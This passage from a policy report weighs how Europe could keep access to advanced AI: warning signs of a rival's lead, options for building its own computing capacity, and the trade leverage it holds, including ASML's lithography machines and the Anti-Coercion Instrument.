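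On the continent, these strengths belong to different organisations. The AI Office has the strongest legal powers over developers, but Negele and colleagues consider it too small to keep even the other EU institutions informed. INESIA answers to both the French national security secretariat and the economics ministry, but critics fear rivalry among its member institutes. Many of the best-qualified German scientists work in Silicon Valley or for foreign institutes.

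Intelligence services could discover what a laboratory is hiding, but they need technical experts to understand what they find. Spying on an American company would also be a serious matter between allies.

In the short term, EU states have little choice but to rely on Britain for warnings. But British access depends on American companies and on Washington, so it could end just when a warning mattered most. In July 2026 the Commission called for a European capacity to evaluate AI models and a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *The Newsletter* (2026). The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* recommends paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does. This seems the most urgent step, because a test platform is of little use without people who can run it. The AI Office has no defence mandate, but lending some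 of these experts to national security staffs would get around that without a change to EU law.

Ministers also have to believe the warning. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* argues that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is improving. He points out that the American AI Diffusion Rule split the EU into two groups of chip buyers, yet drew no meaningful public reaction. Many European policymakers told him that visits from heads of AI companies had made them more sceptical, because they suspected a sales pitch. Leicht suggests that American security officials should deliver the message instead. That advice has been weaker since June 2026, because a European minister might now suspect that Washington has its own reasons for describing American AI as indispensable.

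Leicht's essay is an example of a good warning. Before the June directive, he wrote that Washington could restrict foreigners' online access to models, and he advised middle powers not to bet against further controls. He was right about the method but not the timing, because he thought the Trump administration was not yet inclined to go that far. Governments should expect their own analysts to foresee the method but misjudge the timing too.

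### Warning signs and false alarms

Most signs of a growing lead also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible false alarm | What the government should do |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory relies heavily on an unreleased model for its own research | All developers test models before selling them, and some delay release for safety | Ask the developer for a briefing and early tests |
| A rival builds computing capacity much faster than expected | Customers may simply want more AI, and a data centre looks the same from outside whatever it runs | Check chip orders and power contracts, then revise estimates of the rival's capacity |
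| A laboratory or country suddenly stops publishing research | It may be protecting trade secrets or following legal advice | Ask intelligence services for confirmation and install security updates faster |
| A government announces new export rules | They may be aimed at another country or a single security flaw | Have lawyers read them within days, seek exemptions and test reserve models |
| A friendly testing body loses early access | The developer may be short of staff or negotiating terms | Raise it with the developer and its government at ministerial level |

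A halt in scientific publishing has pointed to a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb, and he was right. But Soviet spies had already reported on the British project, so Moscow could check his guess against other evidence.

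A simple calculation shows how much one sign should change a government's mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival secretly has a much better cyber model, and then that country's leading laboratory stops publishing. If a laboratory would do this in 80 per cent of cases where such a model exists and 30 per cent of cases where it doesn't, the chance rises to

0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 12 per cent.

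Suppose the rival's government then restricts exports of AI models, and that this is six times as likely if the secret model exists as if it does not. The chance that the model exists rises to about 46 per cent, assuming the two signs are independent. That figure is much too high if a theft of trade secrets caused both.

A precaution is worth taking if the chance of the threat is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the damage it would prevent. A month of emergency software updates and drills for running the power grid by hand might cost €10 million and prevent €100 million of damage, so it is worth doing if the chance is above 10 per cent, and the first sign is enough to justify it. Taking the grid's controls off the internet permanently might cost €200 million and prevent €500 million of damage, so the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. Before doing that, the government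 should wait for the second sign and try to rule out that both signs have the same cause.

Governments may still not know what kind of danger the signs point to. CFG describes five possible futures: AI progress levels off, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, governments agree on limits, or AI automates its own research. A surge in data centre construction fits at least three of them. CFG narrowed more than 40 policy options to 20 that it expects to help in all five futures, including AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure. Such measures are the best response to an ambiguous warning because they are useful even if the warning proves false.

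Accurate warnings don't guarantee action. Fiott recalls that American analysts predicted years in advance how Iran would use the Strait of Hormuz and its missiles in a war, but their predictions didn't change US policy. A government can reduce this risk by deciding beforehand which signs trigger which measures, and which minister has to act or explain in writing why not. Leicht expects no single shock to prompt middle powers to act, because they could fall behind a little every month. European politicians did react quickly to the June directive, but it was sudden and public. For slower changes, a fixed review every four months, about the time some AI capabilities take to double, would be safer than waiting for a shock.

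## How much AI capacity Europe should build for itself

A supplier can withdraw an AI model within hours, but a data centre takes years to build, so European governments have to decide before a crisis how much AI capacity they want to own. They could own almost none and concentrate on using foreign models well, or buy enough computers to run open-weight models in an emergency. They could also keep the people and computers needed to train a new model quickly, without training one at full scale now, an approach called AI latency. Or they could join other democracies in building a frontier AI developer.

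| Level | Rough cost | Time needed | Protection in a cutoff | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide adoption of foreign AI | Ordinary budgets of companies and ministries | Can start at once | None | The supplier stops the service |
| Local reserve for open-weight models | $1 billion per 10,000 chips | One to two years | Keeps essential services going | Nobody tests it, or its models grow old |
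| AI latency | $5 billion, then about $1.6 billion a year | Two to four years | Also lets Europe improve its models | Governments can't agree when to start |
| Coalition frontier developer | $500 billion over four years | At least two years | Nearly complete, if it succeeds | Members leave, chips stop arriving, or it never catches up |

The times are rough estimates, as are the costs of the middle two levels. The levels build on one another, since a reserve is no use to a hospital that has never used AI.

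### Whether using AI matters more than owning it

Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. According to WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026), a model close to the best available is good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping once organisations have built it into their routines. Some military uses are exceptions because milliseconds can matter.

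The European Commission has moved towards this view. Its special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a blueprint on 30 November 2026 that concentrates on industries where Europe is already strong. He thinks Europe has 12 to 18 months to speed up adoption, according to Fakti's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China*. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which would gain from a policy centred on industrial AI, but the blueprint's count of the most advanced models supports him. It lists 59 from the United States, 35 from China and two from Europe, including Britain.

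Critics reply that a few months' lead could matter much more in future. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of an American AI that finds a better material a few months before a European AI does. If a factory needs 24 months to make anything from it, the delay hardly matters. But if automated factories cut that to three months, the American product could be on sale before European engineers had started. Its makers could then use data from that product to design the next one. So far, though, most factories and laboratories have changed slowly.

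The risk of a cutoff is a weak argument against adopting AI. Suppose AI adds 1 per cent to output in a normal year, and a cutoff leaves output 2 per cent lower than if nobody had adopted AI. Adoption still raises average output as long as cutoffs happen in fewer than one year in three. But the risk is a good reason to have a substitute ready.

### A reserve of computers and open-weight models

The cheapest substitute is a stock of European-owned chips with tested open-weight models installed. Leicht's budget for a much larger project implies that each advanced chip would cost $92,000 to $100,000, including its share of the cost of a secure data centre. At that price, 10,000 chips would cost about $1 billion.

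If an eight-chip server handles 40,000 medical letters a day, as in the hospital example, 10,000 chips could write 50 million. The EU's doctors, who number about 1.8 million, would need only 36 million if each used 20 a day. Serving the whole economy would take far more chips. If 50 million office workers each made 20 requests of the same size a day, they would need 200,000 chips, at a cost of $18–20 billion. Programmers' agents would need still more. However, a well-run server could probably handle several times the load assumed here.

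Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, is an early example of shared capacity. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how AI laboratories and cloud providers pooled machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia to offer it free of charge. One of the providers was Amazon Web Services, so part of that capacity could be unavailable in the kind of emergency for which a government would want it.

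Chatham House recommends that governments require AI systems from different suppliers to work together, and that they set aside money and negotiate with alternative suppliers in advance. A reserve deteriorates if nobody uses it. Running a tenth of ordinary requests on the reserve would test it better than an annual exercise, because staff would notice faults within days.

Theft is a small problem for such a reserve, since anyone can download the original weights. But operators still have to protect versions they have trained on patient records or military data, and make sure nobody has tampered with the model.

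### AI latency

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) propose that Europe maintain latency, the ability to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis. Such a model would be behind the frontier but would keep the economy working. Europe could then replace its models as well as run them. They describe latency as a middle way between relying entirely on foreign AI and building a complete European set of digital technologies, and cite an estimate that the complete set would cost $300 billion and take a decade.

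The first step would be a coalition of willing countries, each with a national organisation that already understands open models. France might use Mistral, Germany its Sovereign Tech Agency, and Britain an enlarged AI Security Institute or government AI incubator. A permanent laboratory would adapt the best open-weight models and practise distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. The coalition would also share computers and good data, train people in every stage of model-building, and make its governments practise switching between models. Members would agree in advance what kind of disruption should trigger a rapid build-up. Singapore already does some of this with SEA-LION, a family of models it adapted from American and Chinese ones.

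The idea comes from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the industry, expertise and plutonium to make them fairly quickly. Its neighbours have to take that into account, even though Japan has broken no promise.

AI capacity goes out of date much faster than nuclear weapons do. The main plutonium isotope in a bomb has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a simple bomb would still frighten an opponent with better ones. An AI model that was good enough in 2026 may be useless against a rival's cyber model in 2028. If chips keep doubling their performance per dollar about every two years, a chip bought in 2030 will do about four times as much for the same money as one bought in 2026. Engineers who last trained a large model three years ago will also have missed most of what the field has learned since.

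Latency therefore has to be paid for every year. A programme with 50,000 chips would spend nearly $5 billion to buy them. Replacing a quarter of them each year would cost about $1.2 billion, and employing 1,000 engineers at $400,000 each would add $0.4 billion. The engineers would need to train a real model every year to stay in practice, so the programme would look much like an ordinary AI company that accepts being second.

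The analogy also fails because Japan already owns the material for a weapon (though most of its plutonium is in Britain and France), whereas a cutoff could stop Europe from buying American chips just when it needed more computing power. Europe would then have to rely on the chips already installed, which may be enough for training. JUPITER, a German supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, six times as many as Mistral used for Large 4, although they are an older type. Running the finished model for millions of people would be harder.

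Ward-Jackson and McBride want the trigger to work like NATO's mutual defence clause, but the June directive shows how difficult it would be to set. The controls lasted 18 days. A trigger set at two days would have started an expensive and unnecessary emergency programme, while one set at 30 days would never have gone off. Two triggers would work better. Ministries would switch to the reserve on the first day, and governments would take over supercomputers only after a month.

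### A frontier developer owned by a coalition

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) sets out what Europe would need to compete at the frontier. Leicht wrote it days after the June directive and doubts that anyone will carry out the plan. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he thinks they depend too heavily on the United States to be reliable members now.

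A company run like a private firm would do the research under a few outstanding scientists. Each member government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company, but officials would take no part in technical decisions. The company would absorb teams from firms such as Mistral without keeping their structures, because in Leicht's view those firms have lost credibility with the best researchers. Governments would provide most of the money and own most of the shares, as they did when they created Airbus. They would commit most of their contribution at the start, so that any government that left would lose that money.

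| Item | Cost over four years, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 3 million advanced Nvidia chips in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of American coding agents in the first 18 months | 3 |
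| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht warns that his figures may be far off, and some do look wrong. He budgets $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million per person per year, which seems too much even with compensation for lost shares. His $3 billion for electricity is too little. Once every site is running, the chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, or about 48 terawatt-hours a year, close to 2 per cent of the EU's electricity consumption. At €80 per megawatt-hour, that would cost nearly €4 billion a year. But correcting these items would not change the total's order of magnitude, because chips and data centres make up more than half of it.

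The five largest American spenders will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, so the whole project would cost less than they spend in nine months. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers could match such sums. Leicht replies that a coalition wouldn't have to, because American companies need most of their computers to serve customers, and a new developer would have few customers at first.

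It is more useful to compare the project's cost with European defence spending. The project would cost $125 billion a year, or about €110 billion, while EU member states spent an estimated €381 billion on defence in 2025. Even with Canadian and Australian help, it would compete directly with air defence and ammunition for money. It would take about half a per cent of the coalition's combined GDP. Governments have borrowed more than that in emergencies, but finance ministries would want to know who would buy the model, and Leicht admits there is no clear answer.

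People may be harder to get than money. Leicht would recruit about 150 senior researchers and most of the project's technical staff from existing frontier laboratories, because they know methods that the laboratories don't publish. He expects this recruiting to get harder as laboratories divide their work into closed groups and rely more on their own AI. The project would also need American coding agents until it built its own, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

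The finished weights would be an obvious target for Russian and Chinese spies. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) described five levels of protection and concluded that no company could yet reach the highest, which would stop the most capable states. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Limiting the data centre's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second would cost little and lengthen the theft to about nine days. The greater danger is probably an insider, since the project would hire thousands of people quickly and spread them over several countries.

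The United States might stop the project before it produced anything, since the chips come from American companies. Leicht hopes that Nvidia would lobby for the sale, because it wants more large customers. Guy Ward-Jackson, on his blog *The Future's Not Set*, argues for a cheaper first step. The same coalition would use its control of essential supplies to negotiate for access, and would build its own developer only if that failed. He also thinks AI may split into many specialised models, which would make owning the best general model matter less.

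Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay adds about $100 billion to the cost. On his figures, waiting six months is still the better choice if the coalition has more than a one-in-six chance of learning in that time that it doesn't need the project. The chance seems higher than that, but this calculation leaves out the risk that recruitment becomes impossible in the meantime.

Leicht rejects smaller versions of the project. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a European company a few months behind will no longer be able to see the models it is following, and that if Washington doesn't, Europe should buy American models. This argument leaves out partial or temporary interruptions in access, the only kind Europe has experienced so far. A second-rate model would help a great deal during those, and Leicht himself would use ordinary economic policy to encourage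 European companies that build such models.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, also considers both routes and concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign frontier AI, because a European project would cost so much. The researcher Ben Harack is more favourable to a joint project. According to the University of Oxford, he argues that it would strengthen its members' AI industries even if AI changed the world only a little. That is true, but $500 billion would be a high price for that benefit alone.

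### Money announced and chips running

European programmes in December 2026 amount to the beginnings of a reserve and of latency. None of them is close to Leicht's project.

| Programme | Announced | Running in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Complete | About 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Complete | About 5,400 Nvidia chips |
| Mistral's data centres | Expansion, with ASML's help | At least the 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 |
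| Alice Recoque, France | Due in 2027 | Nothing |
| AI gigafactories | Up to seven, for €30 billion | Nothing |
| European Future AI Initiative | More than €1 billion in money and services | Nothing |

The first three systems together have about 33,000 chips, roughly 1 per cent of the 3 million in Leicht's plan. Europe has other AI computers, but most of the largest ones promised have not yet been built. EuroHPC, the body that buys supercomputers for the EU and its partner states, listed Alice Recoque among its deployed machines in July, then corrected this in November in *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

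The gigafactories are the largest programme and have already been delayed several times. Each is to have more than 100,000 AI processors, according to the German research ministry's description in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). Seven of that size would have nearly a quarter of the chips in Leicht's plan. Bids were due on 12 November, but Virkkunen told reporters that member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The deadline for medium-sized sites is now 4 February 2027. The deadline for the largest sites moved to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Winners have 18 months to begin operating, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI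 Gigafactories Call* (2026). If EuroHPC chooses them early next year, they would have until the second half of 2028.

Much of the money is uncertain too. Only about €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion share is available now, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The rest depends on the EU budget from 2028, which governments have not agreed. At Leicht's prices, €1 billion buys about 12,000 chips. Industry experts quoted by Fakti doubt that enough companies will rent computers to train their own models. They estimate that about 30 per cent of demand is for training and 70 per cent for running models, but the tender requires an even split. A reserve would also need more capacity for running models than for training them, so Europe has two reasons to relax that rule.

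Seven European countries and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December. Its non-profit laboratory will study models of the physical world, new ways of training AI and tools for science. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, promise €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million processor-hours a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously. That yearly total is three times what Mistral used for Large 4, but researchers would divide it among many projects. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

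EFAI might find a cheaper way to build powerful AI. Leicht considers this hope reasonable but unlikely to be fulfilled, because American laboratories with far more computers are looking for the same thing. He also calls the Commission's older Frontier AI Initiative and the gigafactories good ideas that Brussels has weakened.

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies and research. That would buy only about 7,000 chips, so the unit makes more sense as an investment fund than as a source of computing power.

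New laws could speed up construction. In 2025 the Commission announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. CFG recommends special zones with faster permits, which would attract private investors without much public money. Snabe's blueprint, which is only advice, sets a target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030. That looks out of reach, because if the world total doubled every year until then, Europe would need 48 times as much computing as it has today.

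All these programmes depend on American hardware. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give the gigafactories access to chips, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. These letters may help while chips are scarce, but they would not secure supply if the United States banned exports.

### Twelve months without American models or new chips

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 the United States cuts Europe off from all American AI models and stops chip deliveries for a year. Chips already in Europe keep working.

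Countries that have only adopted foreign AI would lose it as soon as their access was cut off. The hypothetical hospital group would lose work equivalent to that of 167 doctors until it found another model and the machines to run it. Staff who had already organised their work and data around AI could still adopt a substitute sooner than those starting from nothing.

A country with a tested reserve has its essential services back within days. If Chinese developers keep publishing their weights, the reserve can download better models every few months for the rest of the year and stay about as far behind the frontier as before. If they stop, or if ministries don't trust Chinese models, the reserve's models don't improve. A model that was six months behind in January would be 18 months behind in December. With the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubling every four months, American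 models could by then complete tasks about 23 times as long as the reserve's models can.

Latency is most valuable in that second case. If European engineers could double their own models' abilities every seven months with the chips they had, the American lead at the end of the year would be about sevenfold. That is still a large gap, but Europe's AI would be improving. The gigafactories would contribute little, since most would not yet have their chips.

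A coalition developer founded at the start of 2027 would be in trouble after the cutoff, because it would lose its chip deliveries and its American coding agents while still at least a year from a frontier model. If chips had arrived at a steady rate, it would already have 750,000, nearly 200 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. It would probably fail at its original purpose, but it could give Europe an excellent reserve. If the cutoff came in 2031, after the project had succeeded, Europe would hardly need American models, though it would fall behind again if it could not replace its chips with newer ones.

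The value of these protections depends on how likely such a year is. Suppose it would cost the EU 3 per cent of GDP, or €540 billion, compared with a normal year, and that a reserve with latency would prevent a third of the loss. If the chance of a cutoff is 2 per cent a year, that protection is worth €3.6 billion a year, about two and a half times what the latency programme would cost to maintain. A frontier developer that prevented the whole loss would be worth €10.8 billion a year, a tenth of its annual cost. It would break even only if the chance of a cutoff were about 20 per cent a year, or 40 per cent if the project had a 50 per cent chance of success.

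Income from selling the model would strengthen the case for a frontier developer. The case would also be stronger if an American lead could become permanent, because the loss would then last much longer than a year. A government that thinks a permanent lead is possible has good reason to take Leicht's plan seriously, but it would still need the reserve while it waited for the frontier model.

The cheapest way to enlarge that reserve may be through the gigafactory contracts. EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy computing time from the winning bidders, so they could also demand the right to take over the machines during a cutoff. Bidders would want compensation, and the right would need to be in the contracts before EuroHPC signs them in 2027.

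## What Europe can bargain with

Its own computers and models would help Europe survive a cutoff from foreign ones, but bargaining power might prevent a cutoff. European states control several things that the United States and China need, most importantly the most advanced chipmaking machines and access to a market of about 440 million consumers. Whether European governments can use these as leverage depends on what each side would lose in a dispute.

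### When an economic threat works

A threat works only if carrying it out would harm Europe less than giving in, because otherwise the target won't believe it. The damage must also be worse for the target than conceding, or the target will put up with it.

Suppose the United States withholds its newest AI models from European companies until the EU repeals a law on digital platforms. The EU threatens to exclude American companies from public contracts until Washington releases the models. Washington could answer by restricting cloud services. The costs below are invented.

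| Outcome | Cost to Europe, billions of euros | Cost to the United States, billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Europe gives in | 30 | 0 |
| The United States concedes | 0 | 5 |
| Europe carries out its threat | 10 | 25 |
| Both carry out their threats | 50 | 33 |

Without an American counter-threat, Europe's threat would work. Europe would lose €10 billion by carrying it out but €30 billion by giving in, and the United States would lose €5 billion by conceding but €25 billion if Europe went ahead. With the counter-threat, Europe expects to lose €50 billion if it goes ahead, so giving in is cheaper. The United States would also lose far more in a full dispute than by conceding, but that doesn't help Europe if Washington expects Europe to back down first.

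Europe could strengthen its position by preparing. If tested reserve systems cut the damage from cloud restrictions from €40 billion to €15 billion, carrying out its threat would cost Europe €25 billion in total, and the threat would be credible again. Europe also needs a reputation for following through. If Washington sees only a one-in-five chance that Europe will act, a threatened US loss of €25 billion becomes an expected loss of €5 billion, no more than conceding would cost.

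### ASML's machines

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces EUV light by hitting tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to use extremely smooth mirrors to guide it through a vacuum.

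According to Negele and colleagues, copying the laser alone would require identifying and assembling 457,329 different parts. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon spent billions on EUV and failed. The Chinese company SiCarrier is reportedly trying now, but experts think China is further behind in EUV than in any other part of chipmaking.

Refusing to sell new machines would hurt chipmakers slowly, because they could keep using the ones they have and would only be unable to expand. Refusing to maintain existing machines would do damage sooner, because parts wear out and chipmakers depend on ASML to replace many of them. If a factory lost 3 per cent of its remaining output every month, it would still make 83 per cent as many chips after six months and 69 per cent after a year. ASML would therefore give Europe little direct leverage in a crisis lasting a few weeks. But chipmakers plan years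 ahead, so they would start lobbying their governments at once.

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the United States can also restrict them. American law covers foreign products that contain more than a set share of American parts. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends this to products that foreign companies make with specified American technology or software. Negele and colleagues say this brings most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment under American control, wherever the factory is. The United States has offered exemptions from the rule to allies that adopt matching controls. ASML also relies on its American subsidiary Cymer for light sources.

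American pressure has worked even where American law did not apply. During President Trump's first term, ASML was about to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The machine contained too few American parts for Washington to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in the political newsletter amuseonx. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

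**Against China**, Europe has already used most of this power. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that the Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019 and the best DUV machines since 2023. The Dutch government can't threaten a ban already in force. It could offer to lift the ban, but Washington would almost certainly object.

Europe's remaining leverage is older DUV machines and their maintenance. By one estimate, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors, although only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. Losing maintenance would therefore hurt China's AI industry. But Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of the home market from under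 a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter, and a ban would bring them more customers. A lithography specialist quoted by the newspaper thinks a Chinese competitor would probably take over the abandoned machines, hire ASML's local staff and study how the machines work. ASML would also lose a good part of its Chinese business, which made up 19 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The United States may soon make this decision for Europe. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict most remaining DUV sales to China and give allies a few months to adopt equivalent rules before the United States imposed its own. In early December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Dutch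 government has rejected the MATCH Act, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If the act passes, China could still retaliate against Europe, but European governments would no longer have anything to offer China in return for stopping.

**Against the United States**, EUV machines are leverage for extreme circumstances. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories, mostly in Taiwan, make them with EUV machines. The Netherlands could delay deliveries to those factories or withhold maintenance. Negele and colleagues mention this only as a hypothetical case and warn that it could violate the Foreign Direct Product Rule. As they describe it, however, the rule controls where products may go rather than obliging ASML to deliver them. The greater danger is that Washington might retaliate, for example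 by withholding Cymer's parts, cloud services or military support. Disrupting the factories would also harm Taiwan, which has no part in the dispute, and leave Europe itself short of Nvidia chips.

A European government is very unlikely to accept all this to reverse a delay in receiving one model. It might if the United States cut Europe off completely, because Europe would then have less to lose. The machines are therefore most useful for deterring a complete cutoff.

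### The single market

The EU produces about 17 per cent of the world's output, and its trade with the United States was worth $976 billion in 2024, more than any other US trading partner's. The EU has often attached conditions to market access. Switzerland got partial access to the single market only by accepting free movement of people. Negele and colleagues suggest that the EU could also ask AI developers for commitments in return for access, for example to provide frontier models or a certain amount of computing capacity. American developers will need foreign customers if, as some estimates suggest, a single training run costs hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

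The EU also has influence through the "Brussels effect", in which international companies tend to follow EU rules everywhere because making separate products for each market costs more. Most leading AI developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Leicht thinks Europe's market size has recently become less effective at getting technology companies to accept costly rules. A company can also release a weaker product in Europe or none at all.

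A ban on American models would be a poor threat, because Europe would lose access to them, which is the outcome it fears. Restrictions on things that Europeans can replace more easily, such as tariffs on American goods, would be more believable. Conditions on AI companies have the same weakness as ordinary contracts with them, because neither binds the American government.

### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

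*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, sets out how the EU can retaliate against economic pressure. It applies when another country uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision.

| Step | Who decides | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the foreign measure | Commission | 4 months |
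| Finding that it is coercion | Council of member states, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Talks, and assessing whether to respond | Commission | 6 months |
| Approving countermeasures | Commission, with the support of a committee of member states | None |
| Starting the countermeasures | Date set by the Commission | 3 months after approval |

If every step took as long as the table allows, Europe would take more than 15 months to respond. These are upper limits, so it could act much faster, but not within the 18 days that the June controls on Anthropic lasted.

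Those controls probably would not have qualified anyway, because Washington demanded nothing from Europe. The law also requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and a security flaw in a powerful cyber model might count as one. If the United States withheld models until the EU repealed a digital law, the case would be much clearer.

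The instrument lets the EU respond by raising tariffs, restricting imports and exports, excluding foreign companies from public contracts, limiting services and investment, suspending the protection of patents and other intellectual property, and closing off financial markets. The EU can also restrict goods subject to export control, which on paper includes ASML's machines. The response must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. The instrument covers only the EU and its members, so it would not apply to pressure on Britain or Norway alone.

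By November 2026 the EU had never used it, according to *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина*, a Macedonian report by denar.mk based on POLITICO's reporting. In January the European Parliament asked the Commission to use it after Trump threatened to annex Greenland, but the Commission chose to negotiate, and Trump softened his threats. This is weak evidence either way, because the possibility of countermeasures may have helped, or Trump may have changed his mind for other reasons.

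A finding of coercion needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four countries can therefore block a finding if together they have more than 35 per cent of the population, as Germany, Italy, Greece and Hungary do. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counts 27 public cases of economic coercion against member states since 2016. The broadest case directly affected seven states, and 12 states do not appear in the data. In every case, a finding of coercion would therefore have needed votes from countries that were not targets.

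GTPO recommends letting the Commission make the finding, while member states keep control over retaliation. France and Germany want a new instrument, aimed mainly at China, under which the Commission could act unless a qualified majority voted to stop it. The four countries in the example could then no longer block a response. The Commission planned to publish its proposal on 9 December. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it. They are probably right that no procedure can create that will, but a government that only has to abstain needs less of it than one that has to vote for retaliation.

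### How China retaliated in 2025

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each and go into most cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block the company's decisions, because it feared the owner was moving technology and production to China. Four days later China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began to allow exports again in November after a truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

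The Dutch government had legal authority over the company, but China controlled the factory. The dispute shows that even a simple product can give a country leverage. Carmakers can't finish a car that is missing a five-cent chip, and none had planned to replace millions of them within a month.

China had used rare earths in a similar way that year. In April it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them, in response to American tariffs. The rules applied to every country, so some European suppliers of car parts had to stop production over a dispute between Washington and Beijing. In October China announced wider controls, including a rule much like the Foreign Direct Product Rule. It would have required Chinese permission for some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump met President Xi, China suspended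 the October measures for a year.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Stable decoupling* concludes that China's restrictions forced the White House to reduce its tariffs. If the United States gave way, the EU can't assume it would hold out longer, especially without rare-earth mines of its own. Stockpiling magnets and cheap chips might therefore strengthen Europe's bargaining position more than a new trade law would.

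European threats can still work on China. In October 2026 France and Germany said they were ready for a trade conflict, shortly before talks in Beijing. China then agreed to limit exports of hybrid cars, reduce some tariffs and make progress on rare-earth licences, according to *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026) by the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe thinks Beijing made these narrow concessions partly to stop Germany and other hesitant countries from supporting tougher measures. If so, the prospect of European unity gave Europe leverage. But China also threatened to retaliate over a new trade instrument that the EU was considering, as Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026) reports.

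### Trading help against China for guarantees

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes that middle powers bargain with the United States, which needs their help to compete with China. In return for supporting American policy and supplying chips and equipment, they would insist on the same commercial access to AI as American companies get, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres for American developers, investing in those companies, and using so much American AI that cutting them off would be expensive.

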